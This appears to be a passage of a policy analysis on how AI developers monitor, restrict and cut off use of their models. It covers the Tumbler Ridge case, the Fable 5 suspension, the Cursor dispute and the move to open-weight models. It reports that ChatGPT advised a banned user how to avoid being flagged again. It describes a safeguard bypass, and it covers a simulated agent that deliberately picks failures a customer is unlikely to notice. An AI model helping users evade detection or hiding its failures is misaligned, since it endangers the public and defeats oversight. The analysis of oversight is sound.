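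TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the chats described gun violence and alarmed OpenAI employees, who debated whether to contact the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, and that the company's leaders overruled those who wanted to call. Edelson is a law firm campaigning for OpenAI to disclose more, and its account draws on press reports.

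The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the Tumbler Ridge attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. According to Mother Jones, as cited by Global News, ChatGPT advised her through that account on how to avoid being flagged again.

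Monitoring had worked well enough to bring the first account to human reviewers, who could read the text. The ban enforced OpenAI's terms, but it didn't keep the user off ChatGPT and did little to protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI's case for a high threshold is that it has hundreds of millions of users, and many people write about violence without intending any. It told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. This harm is real, and since most alarms about rare events are false, a low threshold would inflict it on many innocent people. But OpenAI could have reported this account without reporting every flagged conversation, because its reviewers had already singled it out as serious enough to ban.

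O'Leary announced or described several changes:

- OpenAI no longer expects a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it will refer them to the police.
- Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.
- The company will set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It will improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems.

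O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new criteria. Work on those criteria began "several months" before her letter of 26 February, and so before the attack. She did not mention searching old bans for cases that would now qualify. That search would be an obvious step for any developer that lowers its threshold and still has the records.

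DW reported that Sam Altman said he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September the province sued OpenAI in California, alleging that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). To prevent it, the police would have needed grounds to act in June and some way of reducing the danger for the next eight months. But they could have compared the chats with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI's reviewers could not do.

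OpenAI's staff could read the conversations because this was a consumer account. If a customer held the logs instead, staff could hardly judge from an alert such as "violence, high" whether a threat was credible, and would have to rely on the customer to call the police.

### Why everyone lost access to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it suspended both models for all customers worldwide. The US Department of Commerce had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*.

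The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked all users, not just foreign nationals.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

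If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a model from every customer because of a bypass that gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this interpretation, although it says government testers also considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government could answer that three days after release, nobody knew what else the same method might unlock, and that a temporary suspension was a way to find out before someone used it in an attack.

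The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counted 19 days of suspension. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Mythos 5 returned first to a limited set of American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June.

Customers who relied on the model could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available throughout. The order's early timing also limited the damage, since few businesses could have rebuilt important systems around the model in its first three days. If the model had been on sale for a year, the same order could have stopped thousands of applications that nobody had tested with a substitute.

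When customers regained access to Fable 5, it had a new classifier that Anthropic had trained. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A software company might therefore have found that the kind of task Fable 5 completed on 11 June went to Opus 4.8 in July.

The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide at very short notice. It is weak evidence for the fourth premise, because outside researchers found the problem and the government made the decision. It also shows that a developer needs to know a good deal about its users to apply a restriction narrowly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls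 to establish users' nationality. Those controls would make a future order less disruptive but would require collecting more personal data from everyone.

### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

Cursor is a popular programming tool that offers models from several developers. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. SpaceX already owned xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, and Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had feuded with Altman for years.

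Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It claimed that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also mentioned its responsibility for how customers would use Astra, its next, more powerful model.

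OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of misuse, but predicted what its new owner would do based on the record of that owner's other companies. A bank might reasonably refuse a loan on similar grounds. A company that trains its own models also has an unusually strong motive to collect answers from a competitor's models.

But OpenAI also stood to gain from the withdrawal, because it sells Codex, a programming agent that competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the withdrawal turned model access into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reported that the alternatives OpenAI recommended to Cursor's users included its own Codex extension.

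Users could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor's chat and agent features by entering their own API keys. This would have given OpenAI a direct relationship with each developer and made abuse easier to trace. But Cursor's software would presumably still have handled the answers, so this would not have fully removed the risk OpenAI gave as its reason.

The practical effect would have been modest. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI accounted for about 5 percent of the tool's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He objected more to the principle, writing that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure".

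OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The agreement covers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, relayed OpenAI's statement that the deal included stronger protections for its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made the deal possible.

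OpenAI may have used the threat to obtain safeguards it could not get any other way, but it may also have wanted the revenue. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the new safeguards are vague and repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted more sales before its stock market listing. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that neither side disclosed the financial terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the dispute was about safety.

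### Police, judge and competitor

A developer writes the rules for using its model, watches for violations, decides who has broken the rules and hears appeals. Governments usually give these jobs to separate bodies. A developer may also compete with the customers it judges, while governments expect judges to step aside when they have a financial interest in the outcome.

The objection also applies to inaction. OpenAI's leaders decided privately that a threat did not justify calling the police, and the people at risk did not know that anyone was making that decision. Niki Sharma, the attorney general who filed British Columbia's lawsuit, complained that "big tech has been left to regulate itself", according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

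A developer can answer that any business may choose its customers, and that Cursor had plenty of other models to offer. Developers also need to act quickly, because a court could not approve every suspension while an attack was under way. These are good reasons to let developers act first, but they don't explain why nobody else should examine the decision afterwards, especially when only a few companies sell models of comparable ability and a ban from one could damage a business.

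### Notice, appeal, audit and reporting

Large customers already get notice. Cursor got 76 days, the maximum under its contract. OpenAI tells ordinary users only that it "may notify" them of its reasons. A rule could require notice in every case, with a delay where it would alert an attacker or interfere with a police investigation. If a rule had required OpenAI to give specific reasons, Cursor could at least have disputed them, although a company with a commercial motive could still give plausible safety reasons.

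Both companies allow appeals, and Anthropic's 42,000 reversals show that they can work. But the company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal, and No AI Lockout says users often face "a form and silence". An independent body could hear the most serious cases, such as a hospital's suspension. During the review, the developer could restore access with lower limits and closer monitoring. The body would need to see the conversations, so a customer that holds its own logs would have to hand them over in full to win.

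An outside auditor could catch cases in which a developer wrongly did nothing, which appeals miss because nobody appeals against a decision they don't know about. The auditor could draw a random sample of 1,000 bans and check each against the developer's rules. If 5 percent of bans were wrong, the sample would normally estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The auditor could draw a second sample from accounts that reviewers had flagged but not reported, and ask police or psychologists whether they would have wanted a call. It could also compare how the developer treated competitors and other customers with similar records, which is the evidence missing from the Cursor dispute.

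EU law already requires some public reporting. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its detection systems and enforcement, but the requirement covers only certain features of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and not, for example, a bank's use of Claude through an API. A broader requirement could have developers publish figures by type of customer and reason for action, including the number of serious cases in which they decided not to act.

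After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would score how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers' method would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has also voluntarily promised to tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, though it wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

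If developers had a duty to report threats of violence, companies would no longer set the threshold for reporting. Sharma wants British Columbia to keep pressing the federal government for changes to Canada's Criminal Code. Legislators would have to decide how specific a threat must be, who receives the report, and how long the police may keep it if they find nothing. They could also let a developer consult a trained officer first and name the user only if the officer considered the threat serious.

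Someone must be able to check compliance with any such duty, and OpenAI has resisted giving outsiders the Tumbler Ridge records. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the company had declined to give the conversations to the provincial government. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes OpenAI's court challenge to an order from the province's privacy commissioner, who had asked for its policies and the relevant exchanges. In the families' lawsuits, a US judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the logs sealed because the company had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The judge ordered their release on 8 December, with some redactions, almost ten months after the attack.

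## Models outside the developer's view, and how many customers choose them

Monitoring, use conditions and bans work only on models that a developer or its cloud partner can reach. The argument's fifth premise is that the important uses stay on those models. A fraudster whom Anthropic bans can continue with a downloaded model, and an honest bank may move its work to its own machines to save money.

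### Five places to run a model

Suppose the bank reconsiders how to run its loan assistant. It has five options, which leave the model's developer with very different powers.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | How the developer can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Usage metadata, and the text unless it has promised not to keep it | Block a request, suspend the account or withdraw the model |
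| A cloud partner's platform | Whatever the partner passes on, which may include no text | Withdraw the model, or ask the partner to act against the account |
| A closed model on the customer's machines | Token counts and alerts, if the software reports them | Withhold updates or refuse to renew the licence |
| A closed model on an isolated network | Nothing, unless someone carries records out | Withhold the next version |
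| An open-weight model | Nothing, unless the customer reaches it through the developer's own service | None once the customer has the weights |

Someone else can often see how a customer uses a model when the developer can't. AWS can block the bank's account on Bedrock even though Anthropic cannot read the bank's prompts. If the bank runs a model in its own data centre, its security team can read every exchange and shut the assistant down. As with customer-held logs, this oversight is weakest against fraud by the bank's own managers, and here the developer may not even receive an alert.

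Some developers already sell closed models this way. According to Sacra's *Enterprise LLMs Chosen by Infrastructure Fit*, the Canadian developer Cohere gets about 85 percent of its revenue from private deployments, which run on private clouds or customers' own machines. On a network with no internet connection, the developer has influence only through training and the contract, much as with the Pentagon's Claude Gov.

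A customer can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. But many businesses that choose open weights pay another company to run them. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they take on hosting them. Hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks could log requests and block accounts much as AWS can, but a customer they ban can take the same weights to a competitor.

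### Seeing a failure and stopping it

In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Lim (2026) used a simulation to estimate separately how much it matters to be able to see what a model does and to be able to stop it. Lim varied the customer's access rather than the developer's. The imagined customer runs a country's payment system and has to answer to a regulator for a model that a foreign company controls.

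In the simulation, an agent reviews invented payment disputes. It can recommend holding or releasing a payment, draft a report, pass the case to a person or do nothing. Lim defined four kinds of catastrophic failure: a wrong decision on one payment, a pattern of wrong decisions across many cases, exposure of sensitive data, and a recommendation that could disturb the settlement of payments between banks. One version of the agent is honest but makes occasional mistakes, another is careless, and a third deliberately chooses failures that the customer is unlikely to notice. All three follow scripts rather than running on a language model.

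Lim tested 20 access profiles, which differed in how complete the customer's logs were, whether the customer could see the model's internal steps, whether the developer could change the model without notice, how much help the developer gave and which tools the agent could use. Some customers also had a gateway, a checkpoint that every action must pass before taking effect. Lim combined each profile with ten control methods, such as automated monitoring and human audits, and varied the alarm thresholds and audit budgets. This produced 1.35 million simulated cases.

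| Customer's access | Catastrophic failures | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| No gateway | 5.53% | 0.47% of interventions succeeded |
| Gateway | 3.13% | 39.52% of interventions succeeded |
| No logs of prompts and replies | 6.17% | The customer could explain none of the failures |
| Partial logs | 5.04% | It could explain 37.41% |
| Complete logs | 3.41% | It could explain 78.57% |
| Agent has all its tools | 4.48% | The agent completed 84.51% of tasks |
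| Agent has restricted tools | 0.60% | The agent completed 60.06% of tasks |

Without a gateway, a monitor could raise an alarm, but usually only after the action had taken effect. Logs and control over the model's version helped customers work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Customers that could keep the version fixed explained 99.87 percent of failures, compared with 5.31 percent for those whose developer could change it without telling them. Restricting the agent's tools prevented most failures but also much of the useful work.

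Lim also calculated the share of access profiles that could keep catastrophic failures to 1 percent or less while completing at least 75 percent of tasks. That share was 90 percent with the honest agent but only 35 percent with the stealthy agent.

These percentages depend on rules that Lim wrote into the simulation, so it is unsurprising, for example, that a customer without logs cannot reconstruct a failure. Lim also chose 20 access profiles instead of testing every combination, so customers without version control may have lacked other things too, and the averages do not fully separate the effects. Lim presents the study as a test of the framework, not as evidence about real payment systems.

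A developer may be able to see misuse without being able to stop it. On its own service, a developer has both the logs it needs to see misuse and the gateway it needs to block it. On Bedrock, AWS has them. If the bank ran Claude on its own machines and sent Anthropic a monthly usage report, Anthropic might learn about an attack, but only after it was over.

### Meters and locks on the customer's machines

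A developer could try to keep some control over a model in a customer's data centre by combining encrypted weights, attestation and a licence key. The process might work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the file.
2. The customer's machine starts an enclave and sends the developer an attestation report on the software inside.
3. If the developer recognises the software as an approved version, it sends the enclave the decryption key and a licence key. The licence key is a signed file that permits, say, 30 days of use or ten billion tokens.
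4. The enclave decrypts the weights, answers requests, counts tokens and runs the developer's safety classifiers.
5. When the licence expires, the model stops. To renew it, the enclave sends the developer a signed token count and any alerts.

The prompts would stay on the customer's machines. On an isolated network, an employee could use a storage device to carry the token count out and bring the new licence in.

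The length of the licence determines how quickly the developer can cut off a customer. If it decides to do so at a random point in a 30-day licence, the customer can keep using the model for another 15 days on average. A one-day licence would shorten this delay, but an internet outage could then leave a hospital without its model.

The customer also physically controls the machine. They could restore an old copy of the software to reset the token count, unless the hardware has a counter that cannot run backwards. They could also open the case and probe the memory for as long as they need. If one customer extracted the weights and published them, the closed model would in effect become an open-weight model, and the developer could not undo this.

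Most of the parts exist for a system that counts tokens, reports misuse and stops when its licence expires, but a complete system is still closer to a proposal than a product. Nvidia's H100 accelerator supports attestation, and Red Hat has described how to release encrypted weights only to an approved enclave. Google has offered its Gemini models for customers' own data centres, including isolated ones, since 2025. Monitoring for misuse is harder. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that monitoring the content of models on rented hardware might require advances in confidential computing, and they question whether it would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale.

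### How much use has moved to open-weight models

Estimates of business use differ widely because they measure different things. Traffic counts come from companies that route requests to many models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers the company's AI Gateway, and Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, relays later figures from the same service. For OpenRouter, MIT Sloan describes a study of 2025 traffic, and Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* gives figures from the consulting firm Capgemini for September 2026. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports on businesses that use the data platform Databricks.

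| Service | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| OpenRouter | September 2026 | 72% | 27% |
| Vercel | End of 2025 | 7% | – |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | September 2026 | Over 71% | About 23% |
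| Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% | – |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | – |

All three services show a rapid increase, so the trend is probably not limited to one company's customers. The overall share is much less certain. OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of the world's spending on inference, and it attracts people who want to switch between models. Vercel's customers can also change models by editing one line of code. Databricks may be more typical of established businesses, and its share in November was less than half the share the other two services had reached by September.

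Open-weight models have a smaller share of spending than of tokens because their tokens cost 87 percent less on average, according to Capgemini. A company might send millions of routine documents to a cheap model and keep its hardest problems for Claude. Vercel found that Anthropic received 65 percent of spending in July for 30 percent of the tokens.

These counts include only requests that passed through a service, so they leave out models run on private machines. They measure how much traffic has moved away from closed models, but not how much has moved to where no provider can monitor it. Vercel's open-weight figures cover four labs that serve their own models, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Those labs may be able to monitor some of this traffic, though that might not reassure customers such as American banks.

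Surveys count people or companies instead of tokens. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,494 programmers who were adding AI to their applications. It found that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Of those using open models, 51 percent had one in production, where real users depend on it, compared with 63 percent for closed models. So about 40 percent of all the programmers had an open model in production, and about 45 percent had a closed one. Their main difficulties with open models were deploying, scaling and maintaining them, and they rarely blamed the models' quality for the gap.

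Large companies have been more cautious about open-weight models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that closed models ran 87 percent of business workloads in mid-2025 (National Law Review, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*). In January 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a survey of 100 of the world's largest companies (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). More than a third preferred closed models, and that preference was growing (The Decoder, *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*). Both firms invest in AI companies, and both sets of figures predate the sharp rise in open-weight traffic. But even in August, Kulp (2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*) found that open-weight models were "far from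 the norm" in large businesses, though more popular in highly regulated industries.

Plans and forecasts are weaker evidence. Capgemini surveyed 500 executives, but only 259 answered a question about their choice of models, and 58 percent of those expected to use more open-weight AI, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). The research firm Gartner predicts that open-weight models will run 90 percent of the steps in businesses' agent workflows by 2030.

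Vendors' own claims are the hardest to interpret. Together AI says its monthly traffic grew more than 13,000-fold in nine months, from 30 billion tokens to more than 400 trillion. The growth could come from thousands of new businesses or a few very large customers.

### Cost and control of data

Most of the evidence suggests that customers are leaving to save money. The ifeng.com article *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that AT&T, the American telephone company, processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40 percent of its AI workloads on open models. The company aims to raise that share to 70 percent within a year. In January, the dating company Tinder expected to spend $1 million on AI in 2026. By July, its projected annual bill was $10 million, and it had begun sending some requests to open-weight models. In Capgemini's survey, 59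 percent of executives said their AI spending was significantly over budget.

Control of data is a second motive. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an adviser who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. The adviser spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic. Forlini also reports that businesses have begun to talk about "sovereign AI", meaning control over their own chips, cloud systems and models. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at Optiv, warned that companies that bring AI in-house are "trading control for responsibility".

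Some executives see a commercial threat as well as a privacy risk. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that customers give up knowledge as well as money when they use a model. Gartner makes a similar argument about routine work. According to Head Topics' *Gartner Predicts Open-Weight Models Will Handle 90% of Enterprise AI Workflows*, it says that each step a business sends to an outside model reveals part of how the business operates. Developers' promises not to train on business data don't address the concern that they could learn about a customer's operations in other ways.

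Strict safeguards may also drive some customers away. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that some Claude users balked at the restrictions on Fable 5.

It is hard to tell how much traffic the storage rule moved. The share of open-weight models on Vercel had already risen from 7 to 11 percent before Anthropic announced the rule in June. Much of the later growth came from DeepSeek, whose cheapest model cost about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token. The companies most worried about privacy may also have moved to private machines, where Vercel could not count them.

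Governments have similar concerns about foreign suppliers. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads, and 12 new national AI strategies last year. A government that runs an open-weight model in a national data centre could monitor users and cut them off, but the company that trained the model would see nothing. The government would also decide what counts as misuse, which is worrying if it wants to use the model for surveillance.

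### Four months behind

Developers of closed models can more easily keep dangerous use under supervision if open-weight models are much less capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

How far open models lag behind closed ones varies by task. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, summarises Mozilla's finding that open models match closed ones on coding, following instructions and general knowledge, while closed models still lead on reasoning and complex work by agents. The lag has also changed over time. The investor Tunguz compared scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that closed models had a very large lead in 2023, lost most of it after DeepSeek released R1, and pulled ahead again in 2026.

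Someone with a weaker model can partly compensate by using more computation. Goemans and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An attacker who runs a model privately can make as many attempts as the hardware allows without the developer noticing the failed ones.

### When stricter monitoring protects less

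A simple formula shows how customers' departure can cancel out better detection. Governed risk here means the share of all harmful use that developers detect and stop:

governed risk = share of harmful use on monitored models × share of that use detected × share of detected cases where the developer acts effectively

Suppose that 60 percent of harmful use is on monitored models, and that developers detect half of that use and act effectively in 80 percent of the cases they detect. They then act effectively against 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24 percent, of all harmful use.

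Now suppose developers start storing every prompt, and detection rises to 70 percent. Some harmful users object to the monitoring and leave, so the share of harmful use on monitored models falls to 40 percent. Governed risk becomes 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 22.4 percent. The developers detect a larger proportion of what they see, but they stop less harm overall. In this example, stricter monitoring is worthwhile only if at least 43 percent of harmful use stays on monitored models.

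These figures are invented, and the traffic counts cannot be used in their place. If thousands of honest businesses move their routine work to DeepSeek, closed models' share of tokens falls, but their share of harmful use may not change. Nobody can observe the share of harmful use directly, because developers have no record of misuse on private machines.

People with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave monitored models. If detection would cost a criminal group $100,000 in lost accounts and disrupted work, raising the chance of detection from 50 to 70 percent raises its expected loss from $50,000 to $70,000. If the monitored model's better performance is worth $60,000 to the group, it will then switch to an open-weight model. An honest business with a one in a thousand chance of an equally costly false alarm expects to lose only $100, though it may still leave to protect its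 trade secrets.

However, many criminals do not plan so carefully. The operators whom Anthropic links to Alibaba kept opening new Claude accounts after thousands of bans because they wanted Claude's answers in particular. Thieves with stolen keys use the better model without paying for it, and they put someone else's account at risk.

A careful group might keep using Claude for ordinary programming help and switch to a private model for the steps that would reveal an attack. The developer would keep the customer but lose the most useful evidence, so detection would also fall.

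### Keeping dangerous use in view

A capability lead is valuable even when some harmful users leave, because those who leave have to use a worse model. If the example involves 100 equally harmful projects, developers stop 24 under the original monitoring and the other 76 succeed. Under stricter monitoring, about 18 succeed on monitored models, 40 succeed without ever having used them, and 20 succeed after moving to open-weight models. If moving halves the damage those 20 do, total harm falls from the equivalent of 76 original projects to about 68. Stricter monitoring reduces total harm as long as moving makes those projects more than 8 percent less damaging.

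This benefit is temporary for any one ability. If a closed model learns to find serious software flaws in January, an open-weight model with a four-month lag may be able to do so in May. Software companies could use those months to find and fix the flaws first, but hospitals and small businesses often take much longer to install updates.

Developers can also apply strict rules only to their strongest models. Anthropic did this with its storage rule, so a bank could keep most of its work under zero data retention and had less reason to leave altogether. But people can also use ordinary models to do harm, as the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report showed. Developers also have to change which models the strict rules cover as open-weight models improve. Once criminals can download a model as capable as Fable 5, monitoring Fable 5 closely will catch only those who keep using it.

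Common rules for all developers would remove one reason to switch between closed models. When Anthropic began to require storage, OpenAI could attract Anthropic's customers by promising zero data retention. Suppose that, of the 20 projects that left in the example, 15 went to another closed model and five to open weights. If every developer of closed models had the same rules and achieved the same detection, those 15 would remain under monitoring, and governed risk would rise to 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 31 percent.

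Laws would be harder to apply to open-weight models. Constellation Research notes that Chinese labs lead much of their development. The United States or the European Union could regulate companies that host these models for local customers, but could not recall copies that people have already downloaded. Strict rules for hosted models would also make privately run copies more attractive.

Cloud companies could monitor some of the use that developers cannot see, because the largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Few criminals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it.

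Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, discuss three kinds of evidence that cloud companies could use:

- **The customer's identity.** Cloud companies could check who rents their hardware and why, but critics have argued that this would conflict with privacy rules.
- **The content of requests.** On platforms that run models for customers, software could keep and inspect logs only after a highly accurate classifier had flagged a specific danger, such as work on a pathogen. This is much harder when customers rent the hardware and run the model themselves.
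- **The pattern of computation.** Searching a large amount of code for security flaws may take an unusual amount of inference, though it might not stand out among other heavy workloads.

They suggest combining these signals, so that a suspicious request and a sudden rise in computation might together justify opening a few logs, unless the cloud company had already verified that the customer did legitimate security research. A customer who runs a model on rented hardware might produce only the rise in computation, which would tell the cloud company little more than a token count tells a developer.

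Cloud monitoring would also revive the earlier privacy disputes, with Amazon or Google monitoring customers instead of Anthropic. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and privacy law may be obstacles, that cloud companies would have to coordinate, and that nobody has yet investigated the idea's feasibility in depth. Without coordination, a customer who fails one company's checks could rent from another. A government with its own data centre would not need to rent at all. Some small open models can even run on a desktop computer that fits in one hand, as pictured in Forlini's report.
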